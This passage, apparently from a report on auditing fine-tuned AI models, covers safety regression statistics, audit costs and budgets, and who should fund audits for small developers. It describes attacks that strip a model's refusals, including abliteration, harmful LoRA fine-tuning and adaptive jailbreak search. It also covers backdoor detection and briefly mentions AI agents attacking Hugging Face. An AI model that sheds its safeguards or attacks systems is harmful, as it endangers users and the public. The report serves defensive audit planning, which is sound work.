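Suppose the parent gives usable harmful answers to 12 of the 400 requests and the child to 22. The company should count the changes in each direction. If b requests went from safe to harmful, c went from harmful to safe and n is the total, the decline and its 95% margin of error are:

Decline = (b − c) / n

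Margin = 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

With b = 14 and c = 4, the decline is 2.5 percentage points and the margin is about 2.1, so the true decline could be as large as 4.6 points. If the company's limit is 3 points, the result is unclear, and the company should test more requests or treat the child as having failed. It also needs a ceiling on the total, such as the 29 in 400 the developer promised, and should always compare the child with the original parent. Otherwise, it could retrain every month and lose 2 points each time without breaking its rule.

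An audit result for one fine-tuned version does not apply to another, even if the training data is the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. The company should therefore test the exact version it will deploy. Some services let it start testing before training ends. Tinker, for example, lets developers send test prompts to a model during training (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so they can stop a run that is going badly.

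The company should repeat the audit whenever it makes a change that could affect the results.

| Change | Why the old result may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The weights change again | The full audit |
| A merged adapter | Two adapters that are safe separately may not be safe together | The full audit, after checking the adapter's files |
| Compression | Rounding the weights can change borderline answers | The full audit on the compressed version |
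| New tools | A harmful answer can become a harmful action | Tests that use the tools, with dummy accounts and data |
| A new public jailbreak for the parent | It may also work on the child | That jailbreak, on a sample of the harmful requests |

A business that uses hosted fine-tuning also needs this audit, because the provider's tests don't include the business's own product. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations. They should keep the tests and answers on their own machines, because OpenAI plans to shut down Evals, its platform for storing and running such tests, on November 30, 2026.

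### What hosting sites can and can't check

A hosting site can scan files for malicious code and publish their hashes. If the uploader names a public parent model, the site can also compare the two models' weights. It usually can't check the training data, because most uploaders don't have to provide it.

The number of versions that users make is itself an obstacle to auditing them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face tagged as derived from just four small base models. Sending each of them 400 harmful requests would produce over a million answers to score. The researchers used a language model to check whether the descriptions of about 1,300 of these models covered their task, training method, dataset and safety. A site could easily do this for every upload, but a description contains only what the uploader chose to write.

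Comparing weights is more informative. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) examines ways to look for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its public parent, without knowing the trigger or the training data. *Diff Mining* gives a reason for caution about such results, citing Minder and colleagues' argument that models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to detect. A real upload may mix a planted behaviour with a lot of ordinary training.

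A hosting site may keep a model even after finding that its refusals have been removed. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "abliterated" models. A clear label would at least prevent a business from using one by mistake. Developers can also set rules for models derived from theirs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers modified versions as well as the original weights, so the company has grounds to object if someone publishes a harmful version.

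A business that downloads a model that someone else has fine-tuned should treat the download site's scan as a check on the files only. If the uploader names the original model, the business can get it from its developer and run the regression audit on both versions. If the uploader doesn't name it, the business has nothing to compare the fine-tuned version with, and would usually do better to fine-tune a known model itself.

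## What an audit costs and how to spend a limited budget

Testing all four conditions of the claim about the 30-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $400,000. More than half of that would pay for outside evaluators and for training the model as a funded team might. A developer with only $20,000 could find out whether the claim is plainly false if it ran the cheapest informative tests first.

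### Prices in 2026

Auditors usually rent graphics processors by the hour. In October 2026, Nvidia's H100, a common choice for fine-tuning, cost $3.99 an hour from Lambda and Runpod and $6.88 on demand from Amazon, according to IntuitionLabs. Prices have been rising. Nebius raised its rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, as Asianet Newsable reported in *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). One-year contracts are cheaper, but their rates rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. An auditor who doesn't book early may have to postpone the tests.

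Running the tests can cost more than the fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 to have AI agents attempt tasks 21,730 times, or $1.84 per attempt. The software around the model makes a large difference to the cost. On one set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. An auditor should try several cheap setups before paying for an expensive one.

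Job advertisements are the best public evidence of what experts cost. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI laboratories, offers $65 to $70 an hour in *Biology Expert (PhD)*, $70 to $84 in *AI Safety Red Teamer* and $60 to $90 in *LLM Red Team Specialist*. Its May 2026 advertisement for a cybersecurity expert lists $100 to $150. These rates are what the experts are paid, and a consulting firm would charge its clients considerably more.

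Published prices for whole audits are rare and vague. A 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA cites the US Chamber of Commerce's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and another group's view that the costs are modest compared with development costs. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models in its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That was an incident investigation, not an audit, but it shows that computing alone can be very expensive when investigators use a model to read tens of thousands of messages.

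Secure facilities and delay are harder to price, so these figures are rough estimates. A simple sandbox might take an expert two days to set up, or $2,000 at $125 an hour. Full-time supervision for two months would add $40,000. Delay could cost more than either. If a developer's ten employees cost $150,000 a month and can't do anything else until the release, a two-month audit costs $300,000 in wages, plus any lost sales. In practice, they would probably have other work. OpenAI kept this cost down with its 14-business-day limit on METR's suggestions.

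### The cost of trying every attack

The cost of a set of fine-tuning tests is:

Cost = attacks × trials per attack × (training cost + evaluation cost)

The last term is the cost of making and testing one altered version. With nine attacks and 40 trials of each, roughly as in TamperBench, the auditor has 360 versions to make and test. The total depends mainly on how long each version takes:

| Time per version | Total GPU-hours | Cost at $4 an hour | Time on eight processors |
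|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPU-hours | 1,440 | $5,760 | 7.5 days |
| 150 GPU-hours | 54,000 | $216,000 | 9 months |
| 500 GPU-hours | 180,000 | $720,000 | 2.6 years |

Four hours might be enough for a small model and a short LoRA attack. The middle row is an estimate for a long attack on the 30-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 34 GPU-hours for each attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the time should grow roughly in proportion to model size. A version could take 500 hours if the attack uses reinforcement learning or the tests involve long tasks.

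The formula leaves out human reviewers, who can cost more than the computing. If reviewers check 60 flagged answers from each of the 360 versions, at two minutes an answer, the work takes 720 hours and costs $54,000 at $75 an hour. That is over nine times the computing bill in the table's first row. Testing every version on 200 hacking tasks, at $1.84 per attempt, would cost about $132,000. The auditor should therefore use a judge model and a short ability test to choose a few versions, and run the expensive tests only on those.

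Auditors can also save money by testing a smaller model, running fewer trials or leaving out attacks. Even Hossain and colleagues ran fewer attacks and trials on their larger models. Tests on a small model can show whether refusals are easy to remove, but not how dangerous a larger model would be without them.

Running fewer trials raises the chance of missing settings that break a safeguard. If 5% of possible settings break it, 40 randomly chosen trials have a 13% chance of missing all of them, and five trials have a 77% chance. Leaving out a whole type of attack, such as abliteration, is riskier still, because no number of trials of other attacks can make up for it.

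### Three budgets for the 30-billion-parameter model

All amounts in this table are estimates. They assume $4 per GPU-hour, $125 an hour for security experts, $75 an hour for people who write requests and read answers, $2 per attempt at a short hacking task, and $46 per simulated attack on a company network.

| Work | $20,000 budget | $100,000 budget | $400,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| File checks, hashes and backdoor scans | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
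| Sandbox | $2,000 | $2,000 | $42,000, with full-time supervision |
| Writing 400 harmful requests and testing the original model | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Versions fine-tuned on ordinary company data | $4,500 for three | $15,000 for ten | $15,000 for ten |
| Hacking tests | $4,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| A skilled individual's month of training the model to hack | – | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Two experts testing edge cases for two weeks | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |
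| Outside evaluators | – | $20,000 for a method review | $95,000 for the review and a repeat of the skilled individual's work |
| Training as a funded team | – | – | $150,000 |
| Reserve for repeating faulty tests | $1,000 | $2,500 | $36,500 |

With $20,000, the developer can test the original model and three fine-tuned versions against condition 1. It can also use a free tool to remove the model's refusals, then compare the modified model's hacking ability with that of the two comparison models. If the modified model completes more than 48 of the 200 tasks, condition 3 is already false, because a skilled individual could do at least as well. But a low score would not support conditions 2, 3 or 4, since nobody has yet trained the model to hack.

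A budget of $100,000 covers conditions 1 to 3. The result for condition 3 would still depend on one expert's skill and choice of training data, and another expert might do better. The developer would have no evidence about the funded team, so it could not say that the whole claim had passed. It could register a narrower claim that excludes the funded team, but it should state that exclusion prominently when it releases the model.

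With $400,000, the developer can test all four conditions and have outsiders repeat one of the most important tests. The result for the funded team is still extrapolated from $50,000 of training to $1 million. None of the budgets covers biological weapons. Even the largest budget pays only for a time-limited audit, the lowest of the four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

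These prices apply only if the developer can borrow the hacking tasks and the simulated network. If an expert needs a day to write and check each task, 200 new tasks would cost another $200,000. Few small developers could pay that for a single release.

### Which tests to run first

When any failure stops a release, the developer can save money by starting with cheap tests that the model is fairly likely to fail. If p is the chance that the model fails a test and c is the test's cost, running the tests from highest p/c to lowest costs the least on average, provided the results are independent.

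For example, the hacking tests on the version without refusals cost $4,000, and the developer might give them a 20% chance of refuting the claim. Training the model with a funded team's resources costs $150,000 and might have a 40% chance. If the developer stops once a test refutes the claim, running the hacking tests first has an expected cost of $4,000 + 0.8 × $150,000 = $124,000. Starting with the training has an expected cost of $150,000 + 0.6 × $4,000 = $152,400, even though the training is twice as likely to refute the claim.

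The method review comes first, followed by the file checks. The file checks probably won't refute the claim, but if the auditor has the wrong weights, all the later results are invalid. Next come known jailbreaks and the hacking tests without refusals, then the ordinary fine-tuned versions, the skilled individual's month and the funded team's training.

The developer should fix the order of the tests in the registered plan. The probabilities are guesses, and a developer that fears a particular test could put it last in the hope that the budget runs out first.

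Testers can also stop partway through a test once it has failed. Condition 1 fails at the 30th harmful request, condition 2 at the first successful attack and condition 3 at the 49th completed task. A model that completes 40% of the tasks will reach 49 after about 122 tasks on average, which saves almost two fifths of the cost. A developer that intends to repair the model may still prefer to finish the cheap tests, so that it can fix several faults at once. If the model seems to be passing, testers can stop early only if the plan has a statistical rule for that.

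After the required tests, any remaining money should go where a bad result could change the decision. Suppose the skilled individual's version completes 47 tasks, just inside the limit. Another week of training could show that the model is more dangerous than it looked, and the developer's rules would allow it to withhold the model even though it had passed. If the version completes only five tasks, another week is unlikely to change the decision, and the money would be better spent on more versions for the business user.

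### Should a small budget go on capability?

Every model in TamperBench became much more harmful after at least one attack. A developer with little money could reasonably assume that its own model's refusals would fail too, and spend the whole budget on measuring what the model can do without them. This requires only one version without refusals, not 360. The plan is right for the novice, the skilled individual and the funded team, because a high score on the hacking tasks would stop the release, whereas it makes no difference to the release whether an attack raises the harmfulness score to 0.85 or 0.90.

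But most users never alter a model, and ordinary failures can harm them. A firm's chatbot might have a million conversations a month, and in one of every thousand the user asks for something dangerous or is at risk of self-harm. If fine-tuning raises the share of harmful answers in those conversations from 3% to 6%, 30 more people a month get one. A test of hacking ability would not detect this increase.

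The developer can afford the capability tests and still protect these people. Testing the original model and three versions fine-tuned on ordinary data costs $8,000 of the $20,000 budget. To save money, the developer should keep these tests and drop the large search for malicious fine-tuning attacks on the model's refusals.

There are two exceptions. If the developer has removed hazardous material from the training data, fine-tuning attacks can show whether the knowledge is gone, which is not known in advance. A company that sells hosted fine-tuning also needs to know which attacks get past its checks so that it can improve those checks.

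### Cheaper methods and their errors

Shortening a test saves the most when it consists of fixed questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing for one large collection of tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team estimated scores on MMLU, the general exam, from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%. For tests of agents, the best reduction was by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Hugging Face knows of no general way to shorten tests that require training a model.

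A shortened test that ranks models correctly may still be a poor way to check whether a model reaches a pass mark. The method for agents keeps tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts completed. This is efficient for comparing typical models, but it discards the hardest tasks, where success would be most alarming. A fine-tuned model may also have an unusual mix of strengths, so its score on a few questions chosen for ordinary models could be misleading.

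Repeated runs are expensive, but auditors should be reluctant to cut them. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole $40,000 project eight times would cost about $320,000. It also cites a test on which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed in all eight. Unlike a business that needs a model to work every time, an attacker may need only one success, so for an audit even the 60% could understate the danger.

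Adaptive sampling uses earlier results to choose the next attempt. In *MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025), software combined known jailbreak strategies and discarded attempts that were nearly identical. It succeeded on 97% of 50 harmful goals with an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 66% and 23.3 queries for an older method. Schoepf and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, both now old, and used a judge model to decide which attempts succeeded. The number of queries varied widely between goals, so an auditor can't budget from the average alone. Because the software searches for weaknesses, its success rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

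The same idea works for fine-tuning. An auditor could run 40 trials for a tenth of their planned length and finish only the best eight, which takes as much training as 11.2 complete trials. But some attacks start slowly, and an auditor who stopped those early might have missed the gentler settings that helped Qi and colleagues break the TAR defence. It would be safer to finish a few randomly chosen trials as well.

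Cheaper scoring is usually accurate but can fail on damaged models. Hossain and colleagues marked a multiple-choice exam with a program that looked for the letter of the answer, and it agreed with a judge model 98.4% of the time. But the TAR model often wrote out an answer without its letter, so the program gave it 18% and the judge gave it 24%. A single test of harmfulness is also an imperfect substitute for several. Increases in StrongREJECT scores after tampering correlated with increases on three other tests at only 0.54 to 0.71.

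A smaller model from the same family can serve as a proxy in the search for good attack settings. Hossain and colleagues' results allow three comparisons:

| Attack | Smaller model's score | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA, Qwen3 | 0.81 (8B) | 0.86 (32B) |
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.89 (8B) | 0.88 (32B) |
| Harmful LoRA, Llama 3 | 0.83 (8B) | 0.93 (70B) |

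The smaller models' results were fairly close to those of the larger models, though one was 0.10 too low. The larger models had fewer trials, so their true worst case could be higher. A smaller model can also fail completely as a proxy. In the *Breaking Bad* audit, steering worked on the smaller GPT-oss model but not on the larger one.

The auditor could therefore make all 360 versions of a related 7-billion-parameter model, then repeat the best 20 attacks on the 30-billion-parameter model. For the long attack in the earlier estimate, this would take about 15,200 GPU-hours instead of 54,000 and cost $61,000 instead of $216,000. It works only if the developer has a smaller model trained in much the same way, and it can't replace the hacking tests on the full-sized model.

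Developers could save even more by sharing tests and results. Hugging Face points out that laboratories, academics and auditors pay separately for tests of the same models, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. It recommends publishing the individual answers in a standard format, so that the next team can spend its money on new tests. But a flaw in a shared test affects everyone who uses it. For example, on one test of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Shared hacking tasks would also have to stay private.

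A business that fine-tunes the 30-billion-parameter model on customer-support data can usually reuse the parent model's results on hacking ability, because that data is unlikely to improve the ability more than an expert's month of work did. The business still has to repeat the refusal tests. By the estimates above, testing one version on the same 400 requests used for the parent would cost about $1,000.

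### Why an attacker pays less

An attacker needs only one method that works, and can often copy it. If each altered version takes four GPU-hours, the attacker spends $16 on one, while the auditor, who doesn't know which method will work, spends $5,760 on all 360. Removing refusals may not take much searching, since Wallace and colleagues needed only "mild" adjustments to the training settings to remove gpt-oss's. The auditor also pays $20,000 in wages for the skilled individual's month of work, while a real attacker may work for nothing.

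Some attackers can outspend the auditor. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and the developer in the example can afford only a twentieth of what the funded team would spend. The auditor's one advantage is that a single audit before release can protect everyone the model might harm.

Attacks also get cheaper over time. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough capability tests cost millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At those rates, a result that takes $1,000 of computing in an audit would cost about $1 to $110 a year later, possibly with a newer model. Rising processor rental prices offset only a little of this fall. Testers should therefore spend more on computing than they expect an attacker to be able to spend today.

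### Who should pay for small developers

Whether a developer can afford an audit depends on what it spent on the model. Training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens would take very roughly 3.75 million H100-hours, or $8.8 million at the March 2026 contract price. A $400,000 audit would add less than 5%, and the developer should pay for it as part of the model's development cost. But a small company that spends $10,000 fine-tuning someone else's model can't pay 40 times as much to test it. If the fine-tuned model is meant for ordinary business use, the company can reuse the parent model's capability results and pay only for the refusal tests. If the company has trained the model in security or biology, those results no longer apply, and it needs outside funding for the audit or should not publish the weights.

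*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. $10 million would pay for 25 audits at $400,000 each. The fund is meant mainly to make evaluators independent of large companies, but it could also pay for audits of small developers' models.

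Large companies may object to paying for audits of their competitors' models. But those that sell computing or services to users of open models benefit from the releases, so it is reasonable to ask them to contribute. A voluntary fund could lose money if a major contributor disliked a report and withdrew. Contributions required by law would be more dependable, provided the companies had no say in which models the fund tested.

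Donated computing is useful but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI gave METR the $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR read the evidence with an OpenAI model, a version of which had taken part in the attack. The Next Web observed that OpenAI had supplied the subject of the inquiry, the tool and the funding. An evaluator should be able to spend donated credits on any provider's machines, or at least run some of the analysis with another company's model.

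Governments have made more progress on deciding who may carry out audits than on who will pay for them. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which would require a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, but The Next Web reports that it is still undecided who will pay for the computing. Insurers and business customers could also create demand by insisting on outside audits, according to The Decoder. That would probably help least with free models from small developers, who may have no insurer or paying customers.

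Public money would go furthest on things that many audits can share, such as private hacking tasks, simulated networks and secure machines. If 20 developers each used a $200,000 set of tasks for one audit, the tasks would cost $10,000 per audit. The public body funding the tasks would have to replace them regularly and limit how often each developer could use them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, suggests timing outside evaluations, and setting their depth, so that they are likely to produce meaningful results. For a small developer, that could mean a subsidised method review before every release and a full independent test only when the early results are close to a pass mark.
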